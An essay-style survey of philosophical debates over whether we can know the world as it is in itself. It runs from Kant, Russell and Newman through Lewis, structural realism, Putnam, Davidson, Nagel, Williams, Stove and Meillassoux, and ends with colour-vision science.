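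Other critics say that Langton took Kant's words out of context. *Langton on Things in Themselves* (Falkenstein, 2001) objects that she neglects the ideality of space and time. Kant thought that spatial relations depend on us, but Langton treats them as the part of reality that we do know. Her *Reply to Lorne Falkenstein* (Langton, 2011) maintains that Kant's claim is about the limits of our knowledge and is not a form of idealism. *Things in Themselves and the Inner/Outer Dichotomy in Kant's Amphiboly* (de Araujo, 2022) examines the chapter of the *Critique* that provides most of Langton's evidence. Kant writes there that every substance must have an inner nature, but de Araujo takes him to be stating Leibniz's view in order to criticise it. Later in the chapter, Kant denies that we may assume there are objects of pure thought beyond appearances. De Araujo concludes that, for Kant, we cannot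 even be certain that the objects we experience have an intrinsic nature.

These are serious objections to Langton's account of Kant, who insisted that space is ideal. They weaken the argument itself much less, since a realist about space could use it.

### What a blind man could learn about a picture

Bertrand Russell reached a similar view. In *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, Demopoulos and Friedman describe the theory in his 1927 book as a version of Locke's. Russell assumed that different perceptions have different causes. If a woman hears two notes at once, two different stimuli have reached her ear. She can order the notes from low to high, so the stimuli must also form a series in some respect that corresponds to pitch. She can't tell from hearing them what that respect is. Russell concluded that we can infer the structure of the physical world from our perceptions,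 but nothing else about it.

Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician, thought this view very attractive but could not accept it as it stood. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, compared what Russell allows us to know with what a blind man could be told about a picture. He also explained what it means for two systems to have the same structure. Suppose we draw a dot for each person in a group and join two dots with a line whenever the two people know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group, although dots and lines are nothing like people and acquaintance. In general, two systems share a structure if we can pair off their members so that two members of one system are related exactly when their partners in the other are.

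Newman thought that structure in this sense gives a meaning to the claim that matter consists of atoms, although nobody can perceive an atom. The London Underground is easiest to describe by giving a plan of each station and then a map on which every station is a dot. He suggested that the claim about atoms means that matter also divides into groups in this way.

### Newman's objection

Suppose the woman hears a low note, a middle note and a high note. Call their causes A, B and C. If she knows only structure, she can say that some relation puts A, B and C in that order, but not what the relation is.

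In Russell's logic, any class of pairs counts as a relation. So the class containing just the pairs (A, B), (B, C) and (A, C) is a relation, and it puts A before B and B before C. It exists whatever the three things are, whether vibrations in the air or two tomatoes and a cathedral. Other classes of pairs put the same things in the opposite order or join them in a ring. Three things make six ordered pairs of different things, so there are 2⁶, or 64, classes of such pairs, each of which is a relation. When the woman says that some relation puts A, B and C in order, she therefore says only that there are three of them.

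By contrast, the claim that A vibrates more slowly than B, and B more slowly than C, is informative because it might be false, but the woman must know what vibrating is to make it. Newman's objection applies to the world as a whole in the same way. If we say only that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we have said no more than how many things it must contain.

Newman considered restricting Russell's claim to relations defined by more than a list of the pairs they hold between. This restriction is too weak, because once we have named the three things, "has a name that comes earlier in the alphabet" is such a relation, and different names would produce a different order. Russell could insist that the relation must be important, but Newman answered that we can't compare the importance of relations about which we know nothing else. Importance would have to be one of the basic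 qualities of the world, which he thought absurd.

The American philosopher David Lewis later defended something close to what Newman found absurd. He held that a few properties and relations are "natural", meaning that they mark real similarities between things. Having a certain mass is natural, but being either a tomato or a cathedral is not. There might be no natural relation that puts A, B and C in order, so saying that there is one is informative. This answers the charge of triviality for anyone who accepts naturalness as a basic feature of the world. But Newman had already pointed out that we would still need evidence that some structures are not produced by any relation of the favoured kind.

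Russell responded by giving up the claim that we know only structure. He wrote to Newman on 24 April 1928 that he had not really meant it, and that he had always assumed that perceived and unperceived things belong to one continuous space and time. Landini, in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the letter as published, so the letter's meaning is disputed. According to *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman*, Russell could already escape Newman's objection because he thought we perceive some relations.

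Newman had proposed a similar repair. If we know directly what it is for two events to be next to each other, it is informative to say that unperceived events have a certain structure with respect to that relation. But he saw that we learn about nearness from our own experience, and would have to extend the idea to the inside of an atom. And if we can know one non-structural thing about the unperceived world, it is hard to say why we can't know others. The claim that we know only structure in Newman's sense is therefore untenable, but we can still make the weaker claim that we may know how things are arranged in space and time and what causes what without knowing their intrinsic properties.

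### Swapping mass and charge

In "Ramseyan Humility", Lewis argued that we would remain ignorant of these properties even if physics were complete. The title refers to Frank Ramsey, who showed in the 1920s how to state a theory without its technical terms. A toy theory might have two laws, that mass makes bodies attract one another and that charge makes bodies of the same charge repel one another. To get the theory's Ramsey sentence, we remove the words "mass" and "charge" and say that there is one property that makes bodies attract one another, and another that makes bodies repel one another when they have the same form of it. The sentence describes two roles and states that some property plays each of them, without naming the property.

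*Quiddistic Knowledge* (Schaffer, 2005) sets out how Lewis used this. We can describe every possible observation in words that the theory did not introduce, so any evidence for the theory is equally evidence for its Ramsey sentence. If mass and charge swapped roles, the property we call "charge" would pull apples to the ground, and the property we call "mass" would make hair stand on end when someone takes off a jumper. Every scale and electrical instrument would give the same reading as in our world, and the Ramsey sentence would be true in both worlds. No observation could show us which of the two worlds is ours, so Lewis concluded that we can't know which property plays which role.

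Lewis accepted that there are such properties and that we know what they do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humility Regarding Intrinsic Properties*, he thought our ignorance extends to nearly all the other properties of things, since these depend on the fundamental ones. We would then not fully know any quality of a tomato, in a demanding sense of "know". Majeed's (2020) *Ramseyan humility* discusses one possible exception that Lewis allowed. We could identify the fundamental properties if every one of them were a quality of experience, such as the way a pain feels, and if having an experience revealed exactly what its quality is. Few philosophers accept both assumptions.

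The argument assumes that a property has a nature, or quiddity, apart from what it does. Sydney Shoemaker denied this, holding that to be charge just is to have certain causes and effects. On his view, the "swapped" world is just our world with the labels changed. Schaffer defends the assumption by pointing out that a misinformed scientist could believe that like charges attract, and that her belief would be false but would make sense. Shoemaker's defenders can reply that she is thinking of some other property that resembles charge. If Shoemaker is right, a person who knows everything that charge does knows what charge is.

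Schaffer thinks we can know which property is which even if the swap is possible. He calls Lewis's doubt "external world skepticism writ small". Lewis argues that we don't know which of two possibilities is actual because we can't tell them apart, and sceptics argue the same way about dreams and brains in vats. An answer to the sceptic would therefore also answer Lewis. Someone who thinks that reliable methods produce knowledge can say that we know from reliable measurements that electrons have charge. A direct realist might say that we perceive charge itself, for instance by putting a finger in a socket.

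Some answers to ordinary scepticism do not carry over so easily to scepticism about intrinsic natures. Vogel's argument that a simulated world needs extra rules does not help here, because the swapped world has as many properties as ours and laws of the same form. Alastair Wilson, in a talk on Schaffer's paper, also concluded that this scepticism is much harder to avoid than the ordinary kind. Schwarz, in *Quiddistic Knowledge, Quiddistic Belief*, points to another difference. We have beliefs about tomatoes, even if the sceptic says they are unjustified. But if Lewis's assumption is true, Schwarz argues, we have no beliefs about intrinsic natures, and so none that a reply to scepticism could vindicate. Kelly (2013), in *Ramseyan Humility, scepticism and grasp*, defends a similar point. This weakens Schaffer's comparison, but it also makes the ignorance Lewis describes less troubling, because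 it is hard to say what question we want answered.

### Equations that outlived the ether

John Worrall defended the middle position in a different way in 1989. He wanted to reconcile two facts about science. Scientists make very accurate predictions, which would be hard to explain if their theories were completely wrong. But earlier scientists also made accurate predictions with theories that their successors rejected.

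Worrall's main example was Augustin Fresnel, who worked out in the 1820s how much light a surface reflects. Fresnel thought that light consisted of vibrations in the ether, an elastic substance that filled all space. Suppose light strikes a pane of glass at an angle *i* from the perpendicular and travels on through the glass at an angle *r*. If the light vibrates parallel to the surface, Fresnel's equation gives the height of the reflected wave as sin(*i* − *r*)/sin(*i* + *r*) times the height of the incoming one. If *i* is 60 degrees, *r* is about 35 degrees in ordinary glass, and the fraction is about 0.42. Brightness is proportional to the square of the wave's height, so the surface reflects about 18% of the light.

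James Clerk Maxwell later explained light as waves in electric and magnetic fields, and physicists eventually abandoned the ether. Maxwell's theory yields the same equation, so a student today will also calculate 18%. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about the nature of light but right about its structure. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré had suggested much the same around 1900. On this view, called structural realism, we should believe in the structure that our best theories describe and expect that later scientists may reject the rest.

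Fresnel's equation is an unusually favourable example, because it survived unchanged. Newton's law of gravity is only an approximation in Einstein's theory, although Worrall counted this as survival too. Stathis Psillos objected that Fresnel needed more than equations to reach his result, such as the assumption that no energy is lost at the surface of the glass. Psillos concluded that Fresnel was right about some of what light does, and that we can't sharply separate this from what light is.

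*Is Structure Not Enough* explains that structural realists face Newman's objection too. Worrall's followers can include angles and brightness among the things their theory describes, which makes the 18% a substantial claim that measurement could refute. But if they say only that the unobserved part of the world has the right structure, they add little beyond the claim that it contains enough things. To add more, they need to say that the relations are causal, or natural in Lewis's sense.

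Worrall thought that we can know only structure, but in 1998 James Ladyman went further and suggested that there may be nothing else to know. He relied partly on quantum physics. Two coins can land in four ways, because the first landing heads and the second tails is different from the first landing tails and the second heads. But when two photons can each be in one of two states, physicists must count only three arrangements, as if there were no fact about which photon was which. They can describe photons as individuals that are barred from some arrangements, or as not being individuals at all, and the physics is the same either way. Ladyman concluded that a realist should believe in the structure that the two descriptions share and not in individual objects behind it.

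If this is right, there is nothing behind the structure, and Langton and Lewis are wrong to think that we are missing something. The usual objection is that relations need things to relate. A rook in chess is whatever moves as rooks move, but an actual game needs some piece of wood or plastic that moves that way. In a 2007 book, Ladyman and Don Ross accepted relations without things that stand in them. Others say that objects exist but have no nature beyond their place in the structure. Critics also ask what would distinguish a physical world made only of structure from a piece of mathematics. An answer has to mention something like causation, which is more than structure in Newman's sense.

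### A tomato made of bits

David Chalmers has used the idea that physics describes structure to argue against scepticism, most fully in *Reality+* (2022). Imagine someone who has spent her whole life in a perfect computer simulation. Most people would say that there are no tomatoes in her world and that nearly all her beliefs are false. Chalmers disagrees:

1. Physicists tell us that there are things that interact in certain patterns and produce certain experiences in us.
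2. In a perfect simulation, processes in the computer interact in those patterns and produce those experiences.
3. So what physicists say is true of the simulated world, and there are atoms in it, which are made of bits.
4. If there are atoms arranged in the right ways, there are tomatoes.

Vogel treated the computer and the tomato as rival explanations of our experience, but on Chalmers's view they are compatible, because the simulation hypothesis is a claim about what tomatoes are ultimately made of. Tomatoes made of data would be mind-independent, since the data would be in the computer whether or not anyone was looking. Leibniz held a similar view. He said he would call a dream "real enough" if it never deceived people who reasoned well, in a passage that Avnur uses as an epigraph in *The Skeptic and the Veridicalist*.

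The argument depends on its account of what a tomato has to be. Nothing in the computer need be round, so a critic may say that the simulated tomato isn't round either. Chalmers replies that roundness is also whatever plays the right role, so an arrangement of bits can count as round. Someone who thinks that sight acquaints us with roundness itself, and not just with something that plays its role, will reject this.

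Newman's objection also matters here, because if any relation could produce structure, a large enough heap of sand would contain a simulated kitchen. Chalmers therefore requires the parts of the computer to affect one another in the right pattern. Critics can ask whether they do, since a tomato that rolls into a cup moves the cup directly, while in an ordinary computer a processor reads one file and then changes another.

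Like Davidson's argument, this one does not help someone who entered a simulation last night, since by "tomato" she still means the ordinary kind.

### Quantum theory and the observer

All these philosophers assume that the world's structure does not depend on anyone observing it. Quantum theory does not by itself refute this, though people sometimes say it does. In textbook versions of the theory, a particle has no definite position until someone measures it, but a measurement is a physical interaction, and a detector can make one in an empty room. Two other versions give observers no special role and also fit the experiments done so far. In the pilot-wave theory, particles always have definite positions, and in the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of a measurement occurs. In 2025 *Nature* published a survey of physicists, but only 1,101 of the 15,582 it contacted replied,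 so the results may not be typical. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *What physicists believe about quantum mechanics*, only 9% thought that an observer must be conscious, while 56% thought that an observer is needed but that interaction with the surroundings can count as one, and 28% said that no observer is needed. The respondents also disagreed about what the theory describes. Gizmodo's *Survey of 1,000 Experts Shows Quantum Physicists Still Can't Agree on Anything* (2025) reports that 36% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, on which particles gain properties only when measured, 17% favoured approaches based on information, 15% many worlds and 7% the pilot-wave theory. When asked about an unobserved electron in front of two slits, 31% said that it goes through both, 14% said that it goes through one, and nearly half called the question meaningless (The Quantum Insider's *A Century Into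 Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can't Agree What It Means* (2025)).

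## Putnam, Davidson and their critics: does a view from outside all concepts make sense?

Langton, Lewis and Worrall disagree about how much we can know of the world's own nature, but they all assume that it has one, whatever concepts we use to describe it. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked this assumption from the mid-1970s. He called the view he was attacking metaphysical realism, and took it to claim that the world consists of a fixed stock of mind-independent objects, that there is exactly one true and complete description of it, and that truth is a correspondence between words and things. Putnam thought these claims made sense only from a God's-eye view.

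Sankey, in *Putnam's Internal Realism in Retrospect*, describes "internal realism", the alternative that Putnam defended until around 1990. On this view, which objects exist depends on a conceptual scheme, a way of dividing things up and classifying them. A statement is true if people would be justified in believing it under ideal conditions.

### Three objects or seven?

Putnam's example is a world that contains just three individuals, *a*, *b* and *c*. Most people would say that it contains three objects. Some Polish logicians held that any two or more things together make up a further object, their sum, so they would count seven: *a*, *b*, *c*, *a* + *b*, *a* + *c*, *b* + *c* and *a* + *b* + *c*. Putnam denied that either number is the right one independently of how we choose to use the word "object".

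Metaphysical realists often say that the logician who counts three objects and the one who counts seven are cutting the same dough with different cutters. Putnam asked them what the parts of the dough are, since any answer will already favour one of the two counts.

But the two sides don't seem to disagree about the world. When a Polish logician says that some object is partly red and partly black, her opponent can say that there is a red individual and a black one. Similarly, one librarian may count a novel in three volumes as one book and another may count it as three. The number of books depends on what they mean by "book", but once they agree on that, they have to look at the shelf to find the number. David Lewis would have said that seven is the right answer, because he believed that any things have a sum, however unrelated they are. Either way, nobody's concepts produced *a*, *b* and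 *c*. Putnam's example counts against the claim that there is only one complete description of the world, but not against the claim that the world is independent of the mind. Wagner explains in *Introduction sur l'unité de la pensée de Hilary Putnam* that Putnam eventually decided that metaphysical realism, on one understanding of it, is compatible with such examples.

### When "cat" refers to cherries

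Putnam also argued that metaphysical realists can't explain how words get their reference. Suppose that a cat is on a mat and a cherry is in a bowl nearby. We can reinterpret English as follows:

1. Pair the cat with the cherry, and everything else with itself.
2. Let "cat" refer to the cherry, and "cherry" to the cat.
3. Let "is on" apply to two things if and only if the partner of one is on the partner of the other, and change all other words in the same way.

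On this interpretation, "The cat is on the mat" is about the cherry. It is true if and only if the cherry's partner is on the mat's partner, that is, if the cat is on the mat. Every other sentence also keeps its truth value. So even someone who knew which English sentences were true could not work out from that alone what "cat" refers to.

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam gave a version that leaves "is on" unchanged and works in every possible situation:

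| Situation | "Cat" refers to | "Mat" refers to |
|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat, and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees |
| A cat is on a mat, but no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks |

"A cat is on a mat" is true in the first two situations but false in the third, since cherries don't sit on quarks. Button writes in *The Model-Theoretic Argument* that Putnam did not believe reference was this indeterminate. Putnam wanted to show that metaphysical realists cannot avoid the problem.

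Metaphysical realists will probably answer that "cat" refers to cats and not cherries because cats cause us to say "cat", and cherries usually don't. Putnam replied that this only adds sentences about causes to our theory, and we can reinterpret "cause" as well. If our words refer to whatever makes our theory true, a theory that agreed with every possible observation could not be false, but metaphysical realists say that it could be.

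Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, noted that Putnam's argument resembles Newman's objection to Russell, since almost any world with enough things in it can satisfy almost any consistent theory. Lewis agreed that this would be a disaster if only our stipulations fixed reference. But if causes constrain what words refer to, an interpretation has to conform to that constraint, not just make our sentences about it true.

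Lewis preferred a constraint based on his distinction between natural and arbitrary properties. The more natural a kind is, the more eligible it is as the referent of a word, so the fundamental properties of physics are the most eligible. Cats are much less eligible, because defining them in terms of physics takes a long chain of definitions, but Putnam's mixture of cats and cherries would need an even longer chain. For Lewis, a correct interpretation strikes the best balance between eligible referents and true sentences, so people could talk about cats long before they had words for the properties of quarks.

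Putnam called this constraint "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis did not object to the second description, and pointed out that physicists take themselves to be discovering which properties are fundamental. He admitted that he believed in a constraint of this kind mainly because he found Putnam's conclusion incredible, so readers who find that conclusion more believable may want further evidence.

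Lewis also questioned what the argument would achieve if it succeeded. There would still be a world with many parts, and the parts would still fall into classes. Our words would have too many equally good interpretations, but there would still be things for them to refer to. We might not be able to say which things we were talking about, but it would not follow that things such as cats depend on us.

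### Putnam's retreat

Putnam avoided the problem by defining truth in terms of justification. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism* calls this a serious drawback, because he had earlier criticised such views. Presumably Caesar had either an even or an odd number of hairs when he crossed the Rubicon, although nobody will ever be justified in believing either. Putnam could reply that ideal conditions would include having been there to count. But it is hard to say which conditions are ideal without already having the idea of conditions in which people would find out how things really are. PhilPapers lists Michael Devitt among the early critics who regarded internal realism as a version of idealism.

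In lectures published in 1994, Putnam traced his difficulties to his earlier view of perception, in which the mind receives inner inputs and must then connect its words with things outside. He now thought that if people see cats directly, it is no longer puzzling how words can refer to them. He therefore returned to direct realism, drawing on Austin and on McDowell's account of experience as open to the world.

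Lewis had already asked why a magical power of grasping a cat called Nana should fix reference any better than holding her in our hands. The later Putnam could agree that it would not. Yet someone who holds Nana also holds a tail and some fur, and might use the word "cat" for any of these. Seeing Nana directly makes it possible to name her, but something else has to settle what the name applies to.

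### Davidson against conceptual schemes

Internal realists say the world contains different objects relative to different schemes. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argued that nobody has made sense of such differences between schemes. If people had a radically different scheme, he reasoned, we could not translate their language into ours, and we would need some reason other than translation to believe they had a language at all.

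On one view, any language organises reality or experience. Davidson objected that a person can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but would be bewildered if asked to leave these alone and organise the closet itself. Organising nature likewise requires things in it to organise. We could tell that other people group these things differently only if they picked out many of the same things we do, and we could then translate much of what they say.

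Davidson argued that a theory that fits all the evidence there could ever be is true. If fitting all that evidence is what makes something a language, then a rival conceptual scheme would be a set of sentences that are mostly true but that we can't translate. He thought that we have no idea what this would amount to. We know that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white because we can translate it. If we could not translate any of a Martian's noises, we would have no idea what it would take for one of them to be true.

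Languages might also differ only in part. Suppose you are watching a ketch, a kind of sailing boat, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." If his eyesight is good, you will probably conclude that he uses "yawl" differently, not that he has misjudged where the mast is. You can conclude this only because you assume he is right about most of what he sees. So we can recognise a disagreement only against a background of agreement, and Davidson thought no clear line separates differences in concepts from differences of opinion.

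Davidson did not conclude that everyone shares a single conceptual scheme, because he thought that if it makes no sense to say that schemes differ, it makes no sense to say that they are the same. He rejected the contrast between a scheme and an uninterpreted reality outside it. In doing so, he wrote, "we do not give up the world", because we still have the familiar objects that make our sentences true or false. If he is right, people who ask what the world is like apart from all schemes are not asking for anything definite, so they miss nothing when they get no answer.

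The argument also threatens Putnam. *Is Internal Realism a Philosophy of Scheme and Content* maintains that his internal realism depends on the idea that Davidson attacked. Putnam could reply that schemes can differ and still be translatable, as those of his two logicians are. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) similarly denies that Davidson can infer that there are no alternative schemes from the claim that no language is untranslatable. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science whom Davidson criticised, later distinguished translating a language from learning it. A historian can learn to use "phlogiston" as eighteenth-century chemists did without finding a modern word that means the same. These replies allow modest differences between schemes, but they don't restore the idea of a reality beyond all schemes.

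### Minds that could never understand

Thomas Nagel thought that Davidson had made reality depend on human abilities. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, sets out the argument from Nagel's book *The View from Nowhere* (1986). It describes people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. They could never understand some truths that we do, for example in mathematics. If one of them argued that there can't be truths beyond the reach of their language, he would be wrong. Other beings might likewise understand truths that we never could, so we would be unwise to argue in the same way.

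Davidson could answer that we can interpret the people in Nagel's example because we share so many beliefs with them. But superior beings might understand us perfectly well while we understood nothing of their language. Even if, as Davidson concluded, we "could not be in a position to judge" that others had radically different concepts, such beings might still exist. His argument rules them out only if we also assume that nothing can be a language unless we could recognise it as one.

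Edward thinks Nagel misunderstood Davidson. A child who can play chess may be unable to understand how a player could have forced checkmate in four moves, even after the players demonstrate it on the board. The explanation uses only concepts the child has, such as king and move. So Davidson can hold that our language could express every truth while accepting that some of these truths would be too complicated for us to understand.

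Nagel's example makes it plausible that human beings will never understand some things, but it gives no reason to doubt what they do understand. When one of his imaginary people says that the cat is on the mat, her statement is as true as the same statement made by a mathematician.

### The world as it is anyway

If a view without any concepts is impossible, objectivity must have another basis, and the English philosopher Bernard Williams proposed one in his 1978 book on Descartes. He argued that knowledge is of a world that exists whether or not anyone knows about it. When two people both have knowledge but picture the world differently, some wider account must explain how both pictures are of one world. If that account also reflects a local point of view, a still wider one must explain it. Williams called the limit of this process the absolute conception of the world, which investigators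 very different from us could also reach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, the book's main theme is that Descartes could not support such a conception from the first-person point of view he began with.

Nagel (1979), in *The Limits of Objectivity*, credited Williams and described how people take each step by forming a new conception that includes their old view and its relation to the world. Locke's example of water that feels cold to one hand and warm to the other illustrates this. Suppose the water is at 25 °C, and one hand has just been in water at 40 °C and the other in water at 10 °C. Heat flows out of the first hand and into the second. Someone who knows this can explain both feelings and see why she can't learn the water's temperature from either. She has corrected a mistake by widening her point of view, but she has not escaped it, because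 she still had to read a thermometer with her own eyes.

According to Nagel, physicists have taken this furthest. They recognised that the things that cause our perceptions also affect one another, and tried to describe them without mentioning how they look, feel or smell. Creatures with quite different senses could understand these descriptions if they could follow the mathematics. A creature that could not see colours could learn which wavelengths grass reflects, though it would never know what green looks like.

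Even if every local view has a wider one that explains it, there may be no single view that explains them all, just as every number has a larger one but there is no largest number. Williams needs a further reason to believe that the series of wider views has a limit. Nagel also says that the detached view conceives of shape and size only structurally. So the absolute conception may leave out the intrinsic properties that Lewis thought we can't identify.

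Putnam doubted that the concepts of physics could describe the world as it is independently of us. In *Reply to Bernard Williams' 'Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline'*, he denies that he ever accused Williams of wanting to describe it without concepts. Williams explained the absolute conception as one on which different investigators would converge. They converge only if they come to mean the same thing, and, as Williams agreed, meaning does not reduce to physics. But the absolute conception is supposed to contain only what physics describes, so it seems to have no room for the idea of convergence that defines it. Williams can answer that a map of a country need not explain what makes it a good map. This is a fair answer if the absolute conception only has to describe the world. Putnam's objection stands if it must also explain how people come to know that world, as the argument about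 wider accounts requires.

Nagel thought that the physical conception leaves out the experiences from which it started. He hoped for an objective understanding of minds that would preserve their points of view, but expected it to be incomplete. We have good evidence that some animals very unlike us have experiences, but no prospect of knowing what those experiences are like. Nagel saw no reason to expect that everything real can be understood objectively. The most detached account of the world might therefore be accurate but incomplete.

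### "We have eyes, therefore we cannot see"

Many people who have never read Putnam believe that human beings can't know the world as it is, simply because they know it in a human way. David Stove, an Australian philosopher, ran a competition in 1985 to find the worst argument in the world. Half the marks were for how bad the argument was, and half for how many philosophers had endorsed it. As Franklin (2002), in *Stove's Discovery of the Worst Argument in the World*, relates, Stove awarded the prize to himself for this one:

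1. We can know things only as they are related to us, or under our forms of perception and understanding, or as they fall under our conceptual schemes.
2. So we cannot know things as they are in themselves.

Stove compared this with arguing that we can't eat oysters as they are in themselves because we can eat them only under the conditions that make eating possible. Alan Olding summarized the argument as "We have eyes, therefore we cannot see." Stove found a version in Berkeley, who argued that nobody can conceive of a tree that exists unconceived, because anyone who tried would be conceiving of it. Berkeley confused two claims. It is contradictory to say that there is a tree that I conceive of and that nobody conceives of, but I can consistently think that there is some tree that nobody ever thinks of. *The Worst Argument in the World* (2017) ranks Berkeley's argument third or fourth worst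 rather than worst.

The premise of Stove's argument is ambiguous. It may mean that we know a thing only by being related to it, for example by seeing it, which is true but harmless to realism. Franklin compares this to a calculator, which displays 4 when someone enters 2 + 2 because of its wiring. The wiring was designed to follow arithmetic, so we can't fully explain the result without mentioning that 2 + 2 is 4. Alternatively, the premise may mean that we only ever know how things are related to us. The conclusion then follows almost immediately, but realists deny exactly this premise, so it needs support.

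Several philosophers have tried to supply that support. Langton argued from the difference between causal powers and intrinsic properties, and Kant from geometry and the antinomies. Franklin accepts that Kant's main arguments are not of the kind Stove criticised, and neither is the sceptic's argument that our experience doesn't favour real objects over a deceiving demon. Someone might also show that a particular way of knowing distorts what it presents, as when lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water. But we discover such distortions by learning more about the water, so they don't help to prove that we can't learn about water at all.

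Franklin accuses Putnam of making the same mistake by inferring "we cannot talk about things as they are in themselves" from "we can talk about things only via words". This charge leaves out an intermediate step, the permutation argument, which shows that the truth values of our sentences don't determine what our words refer to. Putnam's weak point is his claim that nothing else could determine it, which Lewis disputed. Stove's objection also doesn't show that we know things as they are, and Franklin admits that explaining how we do so is a real problem.

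### Before there were minds

The French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux, in *After Finitude* (published in French in 2006), attacked what he called correlationism, the view that we have access only to the correlation between thought and the world, and never to either apart from the other. He applied the name to Kant and to much of the European philosophy that followed. His argument starts from what Brassier, in *The Enigma of Realism*, describes as "arche-fossils", materials that carry traces of events earlier than life itself. Half of any sample of uranium-238 turns into lead in about 4.5 billion years. A crystal that has lost half its uranium in this way is therefore about 4.5 billion years old, and nothing was alive to perceive it when it formed.

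Geologists mean their claims about the distant past literally, as do cosmologists when they date the origin of the universe. *Meillassoux's Virtual Future* stresses that the cosmologists do not mean the universe began long ago "for us". According to Meillassoux, a correlationist has to add something like "for us", and so no longer accepts what the scientists assert.

An idealist can reply that the crystal is like a vase that falls off a shelf in an empty house, because in both cases someone would have seen it happen if she had been there. Meillassoux answered that the vase falls in a world where experience already exists, whereas scientists are describing how a world without any experience came to contain some. This difference does not obviously matter. If facts about what someone would have seen are enough to account for the vase, they seem to be enough for the crystal too. If they are not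 enough for either, Meillassoux's objection is the one that phenomenalists already faced over the beam that rots unseen inside a wall.

Kantians have a different reply, which Kant anticipated in the *Critique of Pure Reason*. He wrote that events long before his own existence are real insofar as the laws of experience connect them with what we perceive now. The geologist's date is then correct in the same way as last Tuesday's date, because both belong to the world of appearances. Meillassoux objected that minds came into existence in time, so time cannot be merely a form that minds impose. *The Transcendental Core of Correlationism* examines both the idealist and the Kantian reply. Rutten (2024), in *Prison Break?*, defends correlationism against this argument and two others of Meillassoux's. The Kantian reply is consistent, but only someone who already accepts that time is a form of human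 sensibility has reason to prefer it to the literal reading.

Lovat (2017), in *The Loss of the Great Outdoors*, uses Allison's reading to defend Kant and argues that Meillassoux relies on Stove's worst argument. Meillassoux was impressed by the thought that we can't think of a thing without making it an object of thought, and looked for a way past it. If Stove is right, that thought was never an obstacle. Meillassoux's crystal is a problem for philosophers who think that time, or the existence of things, depends on minds, but not for those who think only that we need human concepts to describe the crystal. A thing can exist before the words we use to describe it, as uranium, which was named in 1789, existed before the earth did.

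## What experiments on colour, shape and illusion show about appearances

Experiments might give people a reason to distrust what they see, by showing how much a thing's appearance depends on the viewer's retina, upbringing or expectations. Seeing with human eyes is not in itself a reason for distrust.

### Three numbers from a whole spectrum

Visible light has wavelengths from about 400 to 700 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and a tomato reflects some of them much better than others. A full description of the light that reaches the eye from the tomato would give the amount at every wavelength. A typical human retina registers far less, because it has only three types of cone, the cells that make colour vision possible. These respond best to wavelengths of roughly 420, 530 and 560 nanometres. Each type absorbs light over a wide range of wavelengths, and its response to a given amount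 of absorbed light is the same whatever the wavelength. A dim light that a cone absorbs well can therefore have the same effect as a brighter one that it absorbs poorly.

Suppose we cut the spectrum into 31 bands, and let *E*₁ to *E*₃₁ be the amounts of light in them. If the long-wave cones absorb a fraction *l*₁ of the light in the first band, *l*₂ of the light in the second, and so on, their total is

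*L* = *l*₁*E*₁ + *l*₂*E*₂ + … + *l*₃₁*E*₃₁.

Similar sums give the totals for the medium-wave and short-wave cones, reducing the 31 amounts to three. Countless other sets of 31 amounts would give the same three totals. Lights that differ physically but produce the same totals look the same side by side. Colour scientists call them metamers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a green light adds 7 units to the long-wave total and 8 to the medium-wave total, and that a red light adds 5 and 1. Together they produce 12 and 9, and a light of a single yellow wavelength can produce the same totals. Since none of these lights has much effect on the short-wave cones, the mixture and the single wavelength look the same yellow. Phone screens use red and green light in this way to show a lemon. A prism would split the light from the screen into a red beam and a green one, but it would not split the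 single-wavelength light.

Metamers are surfaces that look the same colour in a given light but reflect different mixtures of wavelengths, so nobody can tell from a thing's colour exactly which wavelengths it reflects. It doesn't follow that colour is only in the mind. A kitchen scale gives the same reading for a kilo of flour and a kilo of sugar, but the weight it measures is a real property of both.

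### Where pure green lies

Realists about colour find differences between viewers harder to explain. In 1968 Leo Hurvich, Dorothea Jameson and Jerome Cohen asked 50 people with normal colour vision to find the wavelength that looked green without any hint of blue or yellow. Their choices ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres. A light that looks pure green to one person can therefore look bluish to another and yellowish to a third.

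Colours can also shift for a single viewer. An entry by Hinnerk Schulz-Hildebrandt in the 2025 Best Illusion of the Year Contest shows nine purple dots on a bluish background. Only the dot a viewer looks at directly appears purple, while the others look bluer. When she looks at another dot, that one appears purple instead.

Colour vision varies much more between species. Dogs and most other mammals have two types of cone. Honeybees have three types of colour receptor, but one responds to ultraviolet light, and bees barely respond to red. Most birds have four types of cone, so they can tell apart some lights that match perfectly for us. Mantis shrimps have twelve types of receptor, but when Hanne Thoen and colleagues tested them in 2014, they could distinguish two wavelengths only if these were 12 to 25 nanometres apart. People often need a difference of only a few nanometres.

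Philosophers have drawn three main conclusions from such facts. The first is colour physicalism, which Alex Byrne and David Hilbert defended in "Color Realism and Color Science" (2003). They identify a surface's colour with a type of reflectance, the proportion of light that the surface reflects at each wavelength. Metameric surfaces have different reflectances of the same type, just as bags of flour and sugar can have the same weight. A tomato in a dark kitchen is still red, because it would reflect light in the same proportions if light fell on it. These colours are not natural properties in Lewis's sense, since a physicist would have no reason to group reflectances this way, but a tomato belongs to its group whether or not anyone is looking. Bees and birds may perceive other groupings.

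The experiment on pure green is a bigger problem for physicalists. If one surface cannot be both pure green and slightly bluish, many people with normal sight are slightly wrong about its colour, and no test seems able to show who is right. Byrne and Hilbert accept this and allow that nobody may ever know a surface's exact shade.

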